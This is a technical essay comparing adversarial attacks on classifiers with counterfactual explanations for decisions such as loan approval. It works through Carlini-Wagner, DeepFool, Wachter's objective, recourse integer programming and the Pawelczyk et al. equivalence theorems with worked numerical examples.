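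In the example, suppose the limit on the L1 change is 0.3, exactly enough to reach (0.4, 1). A gradient step of length 1 changes the features by (0.6, 0.8). The shortcut first projects this change onto the size limit, which subtracts 0.55 from each component and leaves (0.05, 0.25). It then clips x₂, which leaves a change of (0.05, 0.1). This uses only half the limit and fails. The exact projection accounts for the clip, so it subtracts only 0.4 from each component. It then caps the change in x₂ at 0.1, which gives the correct change of (0.2, 0.1). Repeating the shortcut gives a worse result, because the change in x₂ uses more of the limit each time and x₁ falls back towards its starting value of 0.2.

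The exact projection takes essentially the same time as the shortcut. On two CIFAR-10 models, switching to the exact projection strengthened almost every L1 attack that Croce and Hein tried. They acknowledge that Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had already derived closed forms for L0, L1 and L2 in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*.

The range matters most for L1 because the perturbations usually allowed are so large, 12 on CIFAR-10 compared with 0.5 for L2. Without the range, the steepest L1 step would change a single pixel by 12. Since no pixel can move by more than 1, the step has to change at least 12 pixels. For images with random brightnesses, Croce and Hein calculate that it changes more than 24 on average.

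### Rounding to 256 levels

A pixel in an ordinary image file takes one of 256 levels, spaced 1/255 ≈ 0.0039 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. Most attacks treat brightness as continuous and round at the end. Rounding to the nearest level erases any change smaller than half that spacing, and it can move an input that only just crossed the decision boundary back to its original class.

The 784-pixel linear classifier from the first section is an extreme case. With every weight equal to 4 and a score of −1, each pixel had to move by only 1/3136, about a twelfth of a level. If the original image is already on the 256 levels, rounding the perturbed image restores the original exactly.

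Carlini and Wagner repair such failures with a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time. They report that this search never failed for their attacks, and their success rates include the rounding. In the linear example, raising one pixel by one level adds 4/255 to the score, so 64 pixels are enough. This increases the perturbation's length from 0.009 to 0.031, which is still far too small to see. Older attacks hardly had this problem. For example, a fast gradient sign attack that moves every pixel by 0.1 changes each one by about 25 levels, so rounding rarely affects it.

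Other repairs choose the rounding direction more carefully. *DMS* (2024) uses the gradient to decide which way to round each pixel. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) searches for a good combination of nearby integers, one for each pixel. The choice matters because rounding all 784 pixels upwards in the example would succeed but add 12.3 to the score when only 1 was needed.

Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019), in *Walking on the Edge*, measured the effect of rounding. On MNIST it made almost no difference. On ImageNet, where each image has 268,203 values, it raised the mean length of the Carlini-Wagner attack's perturbations from 1.37 to 1.70 in a short run of 100 iterations. The relative increase was larger for smaller perturbations, with DDN's mean length rising from 0.28 to 0.43.

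They recommend rounding at every iteration, as DDN does, so that later steps can correct the errors. However, this may erase very short steps. For ImageNet, they calculate that rounding is likely to erase any step shorter than about 0.1. Their own attack, which reaches the boundary quickly and then moves along it, lengthens its steps to prevent this. Its perturbations had a mean length of 0.28 with lengthened steps, 0.32 with plain rounding at every iteration and 1.43 with rounding only at the end.

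That last figure probably exaggerates the benefit. The same attack averaged 0.16 without rounding. Rounding can add at most 1.02 to the length, even if it moves all 268,203 values by half a level. It alone cannot explain the average of 1.43, so the runs must also have differed in some other way.

### Limits, whole numbers and categories in personal data

Tables of personal data have stricter rules than images. The number of credit cards must be a whole number, and a person belongs to exactly one category of housing. Some features, such as the highest degree a person has earned, can change in only one direction, and others cannot change at all. The permitted changes also depend on the person, whereas every pixel has the same range. A search that treats all features as continuous can suggest a fractional number of credit cards, and Wachter and colleagues' method returned fractional values for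 race.

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, handle these rules exactly for linear classifiers. By recourse they mean a person's ability to change the model's decision through features that they can actually alter. Their method is integer programming, which optimises over variables restricted to whole numbers:

1. For each feature, list the allowed changes and what each would cost the person. A feature that cannot change has only "no change" on its list.
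2. Give each listed change a variable that is 1 if the person makes it and 0 otherwise, and require exactly one choice per feature.
3. Add any rules that link features, for example that at most one feature in a group may change.
4. Find the cheapest combination that raises the score enough for acceptance.

Suppose in the example x₁ can rise only in steps of 0.15, while x₂ can either rise by 0.1 or stay the same. Rounding the continuous answer (0.2, 0.1) to the nearest allowed change gives (0.15, 0.1), and the bank still refuses. The smallest allowed change that works, measured by L1, is (0.3, 0.1). If x₁ cannot change at all, no allowed change works, because raising x₂ alone brings the score only to −0.6.

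A gradient search may fail because no solution exists or because it missed one, whereas an integer-programming solver can prove that none exists. In Ustun and colleagues' experiments, the solver took under 0.1 seconds to find the best action or prove that there was no solution.

They used this to check whole models. On credit data for 30,000 people, increasing a training penalty that removes features had little effect on test error but left some people with no way to obtain credit. They traced the problem to a feature recording whether someone had ever defaulted on a loan, which no one can change. Replacing it with a feature for recent defaults would let people recover.

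The solver enforces only the rules someone has written down. In another experiment, Ustun and colleagues treated every feature except age and number of dependants as changeable. The suggestions for one 28-year-old included making one payment 60 to 89 days late, up from none. That change may well improve the model's prediction, but it would be bad advice. If the limits on income are too tight, the solver reports that no recourse exists when it does, and if they are too loose, it may suggest raising an income from $50,000 to $1 million.

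The guarantees also depend on the classifier being linear. Ustun and colleagues suggest replacing a nonlinear model with a linear approximation near the applicant. This may still find changes that work, but finding none no longer proves that none exist.

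## The counterfactual explanation objective

Ustun and colleagues' integer program requires a linear classifier. Wachter and colleagues proposed a method that also works for neural networks. It minimises a weighted sum of a loss and a distance, much as the attacks on image classifiers do. For an input x, their counterfactual x' solves

min over x' of max over λ of: λ(f(x') − y')² + d(x, x').

Here f(x') is the model's output (which can be a score or a probability), y' is the output the person wants, and d is a distance. The weight λ multiplies the loss, so it has the same role as c in Carlini and Wagner's attacks.

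Counterfactual explanations are meant to help someone understand a decision, contest it, or work out what to change to get a different one next time. The Court of Justice of the European Union likewise holds that an explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

### Why the formula contains a maximum

If the output for a candidate x' misses the target, the squared error is positive and the total grows without limit as λ increases, so the maximum over λ is infinite. If the output equals the target, the penalty is zero for every λ and the total is just the distance. Minimising over x' therefore rules out every point that misses the target and picks the nearest of the rest, which is the hard-constrained problem again, with f(x') = y' as the constraint. The review *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020) gives the two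 forms one after the other.

A computer can't carry out an infinite maximisation, so in practice Wachter and colleagues fix λ, minimise over x', raise λ and repeat until the output is close enough to the target. This reverses the order of the two operations, since the search for x' now happens inside the loop over λ. The reversal would change the answer for some objectives, but not for this one, provided each search finds the global minimum, because the squared error forces the solutions towards the target as λ grows. Russell, one of the three original researchers, adds in a follow-up paper, *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019), that the procedure may instead end at a local minimum of the squared error, where the output still misses the target.

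*Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations* (2018) applies the same loop to loan decisions. It raises λ until the output meets a tolerance ε, then repeats the search with that λ to find several counterfactuals.

### The solution for a linear score

For a linear score with weights w and the squared L2 distance, the minimisation over x' has a closed form. Let m = y' − f(x) be the gap between the current output and the target. The objective is then

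λ(m − w·δ)² + ‖δ‖²,

where w·δ is the change in the score. Setting the gradient with respect to δ to zero gives

δ = λ(m − w·δ)w.

The bracket is a single number, so the change runs along w. Putting δ = tw and solving for t gives

δ = λm / (1 + λ‖w‖²) · w,

and the output still falls short of the target by m / (1 + λ‖w‖²).

In the two-feature example, w = (3, 4), so ‖w‖² = 25, and the applicant's score is −1. A target of 0 puts the applicant on the decision boundary, and a target of 0.1 slightly past it.

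| Target y' | λ | Change (δ₁, δ₂) | L2 length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | (0.060, 0.080) | 0.100 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | (0.115, 0.154) | 0.192 | −0.038 |
| 0 | 10 | (0.120, 0.159) | 0.199 | −0.004 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | (0.120, 0.160) | 0.200 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 10 | (0.131, 0.175) | 0.219 | 0.096 |

With a target of 0, the score never reaches the boundary. The factor 1 + λ‖w‖² is the same for every applicant, so at λ = 1 the method closes 25/26 of the gap for everyone the bank has refused, and the bank would still refuse them all.

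Aiming slightly past the boundary solves this. With a target of 0.1, the solution reaches the boundary at λ = 0.4 and is the shortest change that does so. As λ increases further, the change grows towards a limit 10% longer than necessary. An applicant who starts further from the boundary needs a larger λ to reach it. The applicant at (0.1, 0.1), whose score is −2.1, needs λ = 0.84.

The tolerance also affects whether the search ends at a point the bank accepts. If the target score is 0 and the search stops once the score is within 0.05 of it, the search can stop at λ = 0.76 with a score of −0.05, which the bank refuses. If the target is 0.1 with the same tolerance, the search stops only at scores of at least 0.05, all of which the bank accepts.

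Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, derive the same solution with λ multiplying the distance term. The shortfall is then λm / (λ + ‖w‖²), which shrinks as λ falls, but they describe increasing λ until the output reaches the target. Szegedy and colleagues' instruction contains the same mistake. In the example, raising Pawelczyk and colleagues' λ from 1 to 25 moves the score away from the target, from −0.038 to −0.5.

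### Hitting a target or passing a threshold

The squared error penalises an output above the target as much as one equally far below it. This matters when a feature can take only discrete values, but not when every feature can vary continuously, because the nearest acceptable point then has exactly the target output.

Suppose the bank also considers whether the applicant has a guarantor, which adds 1.5 to the score. Finding a guarantor takes the applicant from −1 to 0.5, which is more than enough. But the nearest point that has a guarantor and a score of exactly 0 has x₁ lower by 0.06 and x₂ lower by 0.08. An applicant who followed this explanation would find a guarantor and give up some income and savings.

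For this reason, Russell only requires the score to be on the right side of the boundary. Another remedy is a hinge loss, which stops falling once the output is good enough. *Generating Feasible and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Outcome Prediction of Business Processes* (2024) uses max(0, 1 − score) when the desired outcome is positive, on the grounds that the probability only has to exceed a threshold such as 0.5. As printed, though, this loss reaches zero at a score of 1, where the probability is 0.73. Apart from an added constant, the loss equals Carlini and Wagner's logit margin with κ = 1, so giving it a large weight doubles the length of the change in the two-feature example.

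DiCE, a method that returns several different counterfactuals at once, also uses a hinge loss but puts the weight on the distance. In its experiments, *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) starts that weight at 10 and repeatedly divides it by 10 until the search finds enough counterfactuals. Lowering the weight is correct here because it multiplies the distance.

### Choosing λ in practice

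Kinjo (2026), in *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations*, reports that many programs skip the loop and keep λ fixed. Kinjo gives three reasons: the constrained problem is often hard to solve, a nonlinear model may have no point that meets the constraint exactly, and λ has a natural meaning as the tolerance for missing the target. The last reason suits a continuous output, such as a predicted price, better than a loan decision, because the bank gives the same answer for a score of −0.04 as for a score of −1.

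A very large λ makes the objective hard to minimise with gradient methods. Russell compares the objective to a deep, narrow valley around the decision boundary. In the linear case, the sides of the valley are 1 + λ‖w‖² times as sharply curved as its floor. The shortfall is divided by the same factor, so making it ten times smaller makes the ratio of curvatures ten times larger. At λ = 10 the factor is 251, and the steep sides force plain gradient descent to take such short steps that each removes less than 1% of any unnecessary movement along the floor.

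Wachter and colleagues raise λ in stages, as the lecture notes *The Penalty Function Method* recommend for squared penalties. They use Adam, though they consider the choice of optimiser relatively unimportant. They run it from several random starting values of x' and keep the best result.

A gradient search can fail even with random restarts, and a test of ten counterfactual methods suggests that failures are common on some data. Leofante, Neider and Yalçıner (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs*, removed one to three values from each input, filled the gaps with estimates and used each method to search for a counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues' method returned a point in the wanted class 84.6% of the time on average, while the other nine always did. On data from a power plant, with two values missing, its success rate was between 65% and 93%, depending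 on how the researchers estimated them.

Leofante and colleagues attribute the failures to local minima. In their version, λ runs from 0, where only the loss counts, to 1, where only the distance counts. Even with λ at 0, only about 80% of the suggested changes worked when applied to the true inputs. This supports their explanation, although errors in the filled-in values also lower the percentage.

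### A distance scaled by how much people vary

Wachter and colleagues suggest an L1 distance in which each feature has its own scale:

d(x, x') = |x'₁ − x₁| / MAD₁ + |x'₂ − x₂| / MAD₂ + …

The median absolute deviation (MAD) of a feature is the median distance between each person's value and the feature's median over the dataset. If five people have savings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, the median is 3 and the distances from it are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 97, so the MAD is 1. The standard deviation is 39, almost entirely because of the person with 100.

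Dividing by the MAD makes the penalty for a given change smaller if the feature varies widely between people. It also makes the units irrelevant. If the bank records income in pence instead of pounds, the change and the MAD both become 100 times as large, so their ratio stays the same.

The L1 form keeps the number of changed features small. With the squared L2 distance, the first small change to any feature adds almost nothing to the distance, so the solution spreads the change over every feature that affects the score. With L1, each unit of change to a feature adds the same amount, so for a linear score the solution with the smallest distance changes only one feature. With this distance, that feature is the one with the largest product of weight and MAD.

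Suppose the MADs in the two-feature example are 0.2 for x₁ and 0.1 for x₂. Multiplying each feature's coefficient by its MAD gives 0.6 for x₁ and 0.4 for x₂, so the nearest accepted point is now reached by raising x₁ alone by 1/3. With the unweighted L1 distance, it was reached by raising x₂ alone by 0.25. The squared error still leaves a shortfall, which is now 0.83/λ. If λ is below 0.83, the best solution is to change nothing.

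Kinjo interprets the distance d as a prior belief about which changes are likely. The point that minimises λ·loss + d is also the most probable point under a distribution proportional to e^(−λ·loss − d). Squared L2 distance corresponds to a normal prior and L1 distance to a Laplace prior.

Wachter and colleagues defend their choice of distance in similar terms. People can use a counterfactual to check their records for mistakes, and Wachter and colleagues consider independent Laplace errors a sensible model of such mistakes. The argument is weaker for someone who wants to change their circumstances, because the MAD measures how much people differ from one another, which is a poor guide to how hard it is for one person to change. Wachter and colleagues describe the distance as a first choice that others should refine for each task.

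### The law-school experiment

Wachter and colleagues tried three distances on a dataset of law students. They trained a small neural network to predict students' average first-year grades from three features: earlier grade-point average (GPA), score on the law-school entrance exam (LSAT), and race, coded 0 for white and 1 for black. Classifiers trained on this dataset typically show bias against black students. A predicted score of 0 is average, and the researchers looked for the changes that would give each of five students a score of exactly 0. Two of the five had above-average predictions, so their counterfactuals describe how they would have done worse.

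Each cell below gives GPA, LSAT and race.

| Student | Predicted score | Original data | Squared L2 | Squared L2, scaled | Weighted L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 3.1, 39.0, 0 | 3.0, 39.0, 0.3 | 3.0, 37.0, 0.2 | 3.1, 35.0, 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 3.7, 48.0, 0 | 3.5, 47.9, 0.9 | 3.5, 39.5, 0.4 | 3.7, 33.5, 0.0 |
| 3 | −0.77 | 3.3, 28.0, 1 | 3.5, 28.1, −0.3 | 3.5, 39.8, 0.4 | 3.3, 34.4, 0.1 |
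| 4 | −0.83 | 2.4, 28.5, 1 | 2.6, 28.6, −0.4 | 2.7, 37.4, 0.2 | 2.4, 39.3, 0.2 |
| 5 | −0.57 | 2.7, 18.3, 0 | 2.9, 18.4, −1.0 | 2.8, 28.1, −0.4 | 2.7, 35.8, 0.1 |

Changing race by one unit adds no more to the unscaled distance than changing the LSAT score by one point. The solutions therefore change race by 0.3 to 1.4 and the LSAT score by at most 0.1. The resulting race values are meaningless. Capping them between 0 and 1, as attacks do with pixels, would remove the negative values but leave the fractional values 0.3 and 0.9.

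Wachter and colleagues instead ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, then kept the closer result.

| Student | Squared L2, clamped | Squared L2, scaled and clamped | Weighted L1, clamped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5, 38.4, 0 | 3.0, 34.0, 0 | 3.1, 34.0, 0 |
| 2 | −1.6, 45.9, 0 | 3.5, 33.1, 0 | 3.7, 32.4, 0 |
| 3 | 5.3, 28.9, 0 | 3.4, 33.4, 0 | 3.3, 33.5, 0 |
| 4 | 4.8, 29.4, 0 | 2.6, 35.7, 0 | 2.4, 35.8, 0 |
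| 5 | 8.4, 20.6, 0 | 2.9, 34.1, 0 | 2.7, 34.9, 0 |

Clamping fixed the invalid race values but, with the unscaled distance, produced GPAs of −1.6 and 8.4. That distance penalises a one-unit change in GPA and in LSAT score equally, even though GPA has a much smaller range, so most of the change moved from race to GPA. Scaling each feature by its standard deviation brought the GPAs back to realistic values. The printed formula divides the squared difference by the standard deviation rather than the variance, so the result still depends on the units.

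With the weighted L1 distance, every GPA stayed unchanged, so the explanations are short. Student 1 would have had an average prediction if their LSAT score had been 34.0. Student 3 would have had an average prediction if their LSAT score had been 33.5 and they had been white.

With all three distances, the clamped counterfactuals change both black students' race to white. The nearest counterfactual contains no unnecessary change, so the network's predictions for these two students must depend on race. The white students' race stays the same, but this is no evidence that race was irrelevant to their predictions. Wachter and colleagues make this point and say that large-scale statistical analysis is probably the best tool for finding systematic bias.

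Scaling each feature's changes by its spread can hide bias. Russell reports that only 6% of the people in the dataset identified as black, which gives race a standard deviation of 0.24, compared with 0.5 for an even split. In an L1 distance scaled by the standard deviation, changing race therefore adds about twice as much to the distance as it would with an even split. Russell notes that if the classifier had been slightly less biased, changing the LSAT score might always have given a smaller distance, and the counterfactuals would never have revealed the bias. The smaller a minority is, the harder it is to detect bias against it in this way.

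The MAD doesn't work for a feature like race, because more than half the students have the same value. The MAD is then 0, and the published distance formula divides by zero. Wachter and colleagues' results include changes of race, so their code must have used some other scale. Russell replaces the MAD of binary features with a multiple of the standard deviation.

Russell also explained a linear classifier's predictions for the same five students. The objective has only one minimum for such a classifier, so random restarts cannot produce alternative explanations. Russell's method instead restricts the changes already used and solves again. For student 1, it found three changes that would each have led to a below-average prediction: an LSAT score of 33.9, a GPA of 2.5, or being black. For student 2, either an LSAT score of 32.3 instead of 48 or being black would have been enough. In this model,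 at least, race affected the white students' predictions too.

Clamping is also impractical for larger tables, because each extra yes-or-no feature doubles the number of runs. Russell estimates that a FICO credit dataset would need about 4 million runs. Some of its columns also mix quantities with codes. The column for months since a person's last late payment can contain −7, −8 or −9, which are codes for different kinds of missing or inapplicable information, so the difference between −7 and −8 is not one month.

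Russell handles these features with explicit constraints in an integer program, again only for linear classifiers. In one of the resulting explanations, an applicant would have received a good rating if their external risk estimate had been 72 instead of −9. Since −9 means the estimate was missing, the applicant knows what to get corrected.

### The diabetes experiment

In their second experiment, Wachter and colleagues used a network that predicts diabetes risk, from 0 to 1, for women of Pima heritage. The network has eight input features, including age, body mass index and number of pregnancies. They searched for counterfactuals with a predicted risk of 0.5, using the weighted L1 distance, and limited each feature to the range seen in the training data.

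The counterfactuals typically changed only a few features. Two of the three women in the published examples would have had a risk score of 0.51 with a different insulin level, and the third with different levels of insulin and glucose. If their original scores were higher than that, the searches stopped slightly short of the target, as they do in the linear case.

These results describe the network and don't support definite conclusions about the women's health. The search treats all eight features as independent, and a lower prediction for a different insulin reading doesn't show that changing a patient's insulin would reduce her risk. Wachter and colleagues left out causal models because accurate ones are difficult to build and to explain to the public.

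### The three objectives side by side

| | Szegedy and colleagues | Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack | Wachter and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Cross-entropy for the target label | Logit margin, with a floor at −κ | Squared difference between output and target |
| Distance | L2 | Squared L2 | L1 divided by the MAD |
| Place of the weight | On the distance | On the loss | On the loss |
| Range constraint | Pixels between 0 and 1, enforced by the solver | Pixels between 0 and 1, enforced by tanh | None in the formula; clamping or capping in the experiments |
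| Stopping rule | Largest weight that still gives the target label (printed as the smallest) | Smallest weight that gives the target label | Raise the weight until the output is close enough to the target |

The place of the weight is only notation, and so are the choice between δ and x' and the maximum over λ.

At any given weight, the choice of loss changes the answer. With the squared L2 distance and a weight of 1 on the loss, the two-feature example ends at a score of 1.42 with cross-entropy, 0 with the logit margin and −0.038 with the squared error. Tuning the weight for each loss removes most of this difference, but that relies on the example having a linear score and only two classes.

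The choice of distance affects the counterfactual whatever the weight. Even with a perfect search, minimising the squared L2 distance changes both features, while minimising the weighted L1 distance changes only one. The range constraint also changes the result whenever a feature would otherwise pass its limit, as the GPA of 8.4 did.

The stopping rule determines whether an accepted point must be in the target class. Szegedy and colleagues, like Carlini and Wagner, check the label, so every point they accept is in that class. Wachter and colleagues check whether the output is within a tolerance of the target output. They can therefore accept a point on the wrong side of the decision boundary, unless the target lies beyond the boundary by more than the tolerance.

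## When the two methods return the same point

With a linear score and the squared L2 distance, the Carlini-Wagner attack and Wachter and colleagues' method both move the applicant in the direction (3, 4) and differ only in how far. In the AISTATS 2022 version of their paper, Pawelczyk and colleagues proved theorems about this similarity and tested it on data about real people. They compared Wachter and colleagues' method with the Carlini-Wagner attack and with DeepFool, and also compared two methods, one from each field, that search inside a generative model.

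The theorems about Wachter and colleagues' method assume two classes, L2 distance, and a score that is linear, at least near the input.

### DeepFool's step

DeepFool repeatedly steps to where the boundary would be if the score were linear. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that with two classes this is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero, in which each step goes to where the function's tangent is zero. DeepFool has no trade-off constant to choose.

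With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to each other class at every step by dividing the gap between that class's logit and the original class's logit by the length of the difference between their gradients. It then moves towards the closest class. When the bank can also refer an application to a loan officer, acceptance and referral are both 0.2 away from the applicant. If the "refer" logit were 0.1 higher, DeepFool would change the features by (0.144, −0.108) and get the application referred. A counterfactual explanation would still aim for acceptance, so the comparison needs either two classes or a targeted version of DeepFool.

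DeepFool also stops as soon as the label changes, so it can return a different point from Wachter and colleagues' method even when the boundary is flat. Suppose both methods use the acceptance probability minus one half instead of the score. The boundary is still 0.2 away, but the probability rises more slowly at the applicant's position than it does nearer the boundary, so the tangent reaches zero only at a distance of 0.235. The bank accepts the applicant there, and DeepFool stops. Wachter and colleagues' method, with very little weight on the distance, would settle almost exactly on the boundary.

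In practice the overshoot seems small. On four networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, DeepFool's perturbations were 4% to 23% shorter than those from Szegedy and colleagues' penalty method, and DeepFool was more than 30 times as fast.

### The theorems on a linear score

Pawelczyk and colleagues put Wachter and colleagues' weight on the distance, so it appears here as a (the λ of the previous section is 1/a). Let s be the target score and m = s − f(x) the score still to be gained. The published paper gives these changes:

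- Wachter and colleagues' method: m/(a + ‖w‖²) · w
- Carlini-Wagner attack: c · w
- DeepFool: −f(x)/‖w‖² · w

All three are multiples of w, so the distance between any two outputs is the difference between their multipliers times ‖w‖. For Wachter and colleagues' method and the Carlini-Wagner attack, it is

|m/(a + ‖w‖²) − c| · ‖w‖.

Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that the two outputs are the same if *a* goes to zero and *c* = *m*/‖*w*‖². For DeepFool, the distance approaches |*s*|/‖*w*‖ as *a* goes to zero, so the outputs are the same if the target score is also exactly 0.

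The Carlini-Wagner formula is wrong for large c because the proof covers the slope of the objective on either side of the boundary but not the boundary itself, where the minimum lies. The proof gives the two classes the logits f and −f, so the loss is max(0, −2f(x')), twice the margin loss used in the earlier examples. This makes the threshold for the applicant at (0.2, 0.3) c = 0.04 instead of 0.08. Up to that value, the change is c·w, as the formula gives. Above it, the correct solution stays on the boundary, but the change given by the formula keeps growing. At c = 0.1 the formula gives a change of (0.3, 0.4), two and a half times as long as necessary, and above about c = 0.175 it takes the applicant outside the permitted range.

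The result is stronger than the paper claims, because c can equal m/‖w‖² or take any larger value. The paper requires equality, which would mean a different c for every applicant, such as 0.04 for this one and 0.084 for the one at (0.1, 0.1). A single c of 0.1 gives the nearest accepted point for both.

A preprint of the paper contains another error, in its formula for the change that Wachter and colleagues' method makes to the input. The last step of the derivation loses a factor of 1/a, which leaves a·m/(a + ‖w‖²) · w. This formula must be wrong, because under it the input would stop moving as a, the weight on distance, went to zero. The preprint then solves for the weight that reaches the target exactly and gets a = ‖w‖²/(‖w‖² − 1), or about 1.04 in the example. With the correct formula, that weight leaves the applicant at a score of −0.04, still refused. If ‖w‖ is below 1, the weight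 is negative and would reward distance. The published appendix has the correct formula and states the match only as a limit.

With a target of 0, the two methods agree only in the limit, because Wachter and colleagues' method stops short of the boundary for any positive a. A target of 0.1 lets it match the Carlini-Wagner attack exactly at an ordinary weight, but that weight differs between the two applicants, with a = 2.5 for the first and about 1.19 for the second.

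The labels can differ even when the points almost coincide. DeepFool's final 2% enlargement of the perturbation moves its point to a score of 0.02. With a target of 0 and a very small a, Wachter and colleagues' method ends about 0.004 from that point, just on the other side of the boundary, so the bank accepts one point and refuses the other.

### Why the upper bounds say little

The main theorems state upper limits on the distance between the outputs instead of the exact distances above. For Wachter and colleagues' method and the Carlini-Wagner attack, the limit is

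‖(m/a)(I − wwᵀ/(a + ‖w‖²)) − cI‖ · ‖w‖,

where I is the identity matrix and the first pair of bars measures how much the matrix can stretch a vector. With two or more features, the matrix also acts on directions at right angles to w, in which neither method moves. It stretches those by |m/a − c|, which grows without limit as a goes to zero. The bound therefore becomes useless just where the two outputs meet. The table shows this for the first applicant with c = 0.04.

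| Weight on distance, a | Actual distance between outputs | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 0.057 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.008 | 4.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.0008 | 49.8 |

No two points in the permitted range are more than 1.41 apart, so the last two bounds rule out nothing.

Pawelczyk and colleagues checked the bounds on real data and found no violations. For a linear model the bounds follow from the algebra, so this result mainly confirms that the optimisers worked. For neural networks they computed the bounds from local linear approximations, so violations were possible and finding none is slightly more informative.

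They also infer from the bounds that the outputs are closer together for people near the decision boundary. That is true, but the printed Carlini-Wagner formula does not support it. With c = 0.04 and a = 1, the formula puts the outputs 0.18 apart for an applicant with a score of −0.1, much further than for the applicant with a score of −1. Once the attack stops at the boundary, as it should, the distance is

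m·a / (‖w‖(a + ‖w‖²))

for a target of 0 and any c above the threshold. This is proportional to m, so an applicant ten times closer to the boundary gets outputs ten times closer together.

### Searching inside a generative model

The remaining two methods are meant to avoid unrealistic inputs. A generative model decodes short lists of numbers, called latent codes, into new inputs that resemble its training data, and a search can change the code instead of the input itself. If the model is good, every decoded point looks like a plausible applicant or image.

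Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2019), in *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data*, proposed such a method for counterfactuals, called C-CHVAE (counterfactual conditional heterogeneous autoencoder). It separates protected features, such as age, from those that a person can change. An encoder turns the person's features into a code z, and a decoder turns codes back into the changeable features. The search finds the smallest δ for which the decoded version of z + δ, combined with the original protected features, gets a different decision:

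1. Draw random codes from a thin shell around z.
2. Decode each one and give the result to the classifier.
3. If no decision changes, move to the next shell outwards.
4. Otherwise return the successful point whose code is closest to z.

The search stops if it leaves the range of codes seen in training, and reports that no counterfactual fits the data. It doesn't need gradients or a hand-made distance between, for example, two occupations.

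On artificial data with three clusters, methods that searched the original features put many counterfactuals in a corner where no data occur, while most of C-CHVAE's fell inside the clusters. On two credit datasets, C-CHVAE's counterfactuals were also less likely to be outliers, by up to 20 percentage points on one of them. However, they generally required people to make larger changes, measured in percentiles of each feature.

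On the adversarial side, Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, wanted images and sentences that a classifier might meet in practice. They trained a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to produce realistic data by competing with a network that compares its output with real examples. A separately trained inverter finds the generator's code for a given input. The attack searches for the nearest code whose decoded version changes the prediction, again by sampling in widening shells. For handwritten digits, each code had 64 numbers, and the attack drew 5,000 samples from each shell of width 0.01. A second version, which starts with a wide range and narrows it, was about four times as fast and gave similar results.

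The altered digits look handwritten. In one example, dimming the vertical stroke of a 5 made a network read it as a 3. In photographs, sharpening a roof or narrowing a building changed the predicted label from "church" to "tower". Zhao, Dua and Singh present these examples partly as a way to understand what the classifier responds to, which is also the purpose of a counterfactual explanation.

The two objectives are identical if C-CHVAE has no protected features and both methods use the same encoder and decoder. C-CHVAE minimises ‖δ‖. The attack minimises the distance between the new code and z, which is also ‖δ‖ if the new code is z + δ. Both methods have the same constraint. This proof doesn't need a linear classifier, but it excludes the protected features that the "conditional" in C-CHVAE's name refers to.

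The two methods can return different points even when their objectives are identical, because both search randomly. Pawelczyk and colleagues show that the points are at most L(r₁ + r₂) apart, where r₁ and r₂ are the distances from z at which the two searches succeed, and L limits how far the decoded point can move per unit change in the code.

An example in which the code is a single number shows how loose this bound is. Suppose applicants lie along the line x₂ = 0.25 + x₁/4, and the decoder maps z to the point (z, 0.25 + z/4). The applicant at (0.2, 0.3) has code 0.2, and the nearest accepted code is 0.45. If the shells are 0.1 wide, both searches succeed somewhere between 0.45 and 0.5, so their outputs are at most about 0.05 apart, while the bound on that distance is more than 0.5. The bound uses only the triangle inequality, so it would hold for any two points decoded from codes within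 those radii, whether or not they changed the decision.

The example also shows how these two methods can disagree with the gradient-based methods, since x₁ changes four times as much as x₂ along the line but less than x₂ along the gradient.

### Experiments on income, bail and credit

Pawelczyk and colleagues used three datasets. Adult has 48,842 people, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. COMPAS covers 10,000 defendants, and the outcome is release on bail. German Credit has 1,000 credit applications. On each dataset, they trained a logistic regression, which has a linear score, and a small neural network. They then searched for changes that would turn unfavourable predictions into favourable ones. The models' accuracy was between 71% and 85%.

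To compare how two methods changed the same person's data, they ranked the features by how each method had changed them and calculated the Spearman correlation between the rankings. The correlation is 1 if the orders agree and 0 if they are unrelated. The table gives averages over people. Its last column covers the three pairs that combine a gradient-based method with one that searches latent codes.

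| Data and model | Wachter / Carlini-Wagner | Wachter / DeepFool | C-CHVAE / natural adversarial | Mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.80–0.86 |
| Adult, network | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.63–0.74 |
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.57–0.68 |
| COMPAS, network | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.65–0.71 |
| German Credit, logistic regression | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.44–0.57 |
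| German Credit, network | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.71–0.72 |

How similar the two methods' results are depends more on how each method searches than on which field it comes from. In every row of the table, Wachter and colleagues' counterfactuals resemble the gradient-based attacks more than C-CHVAE's do.

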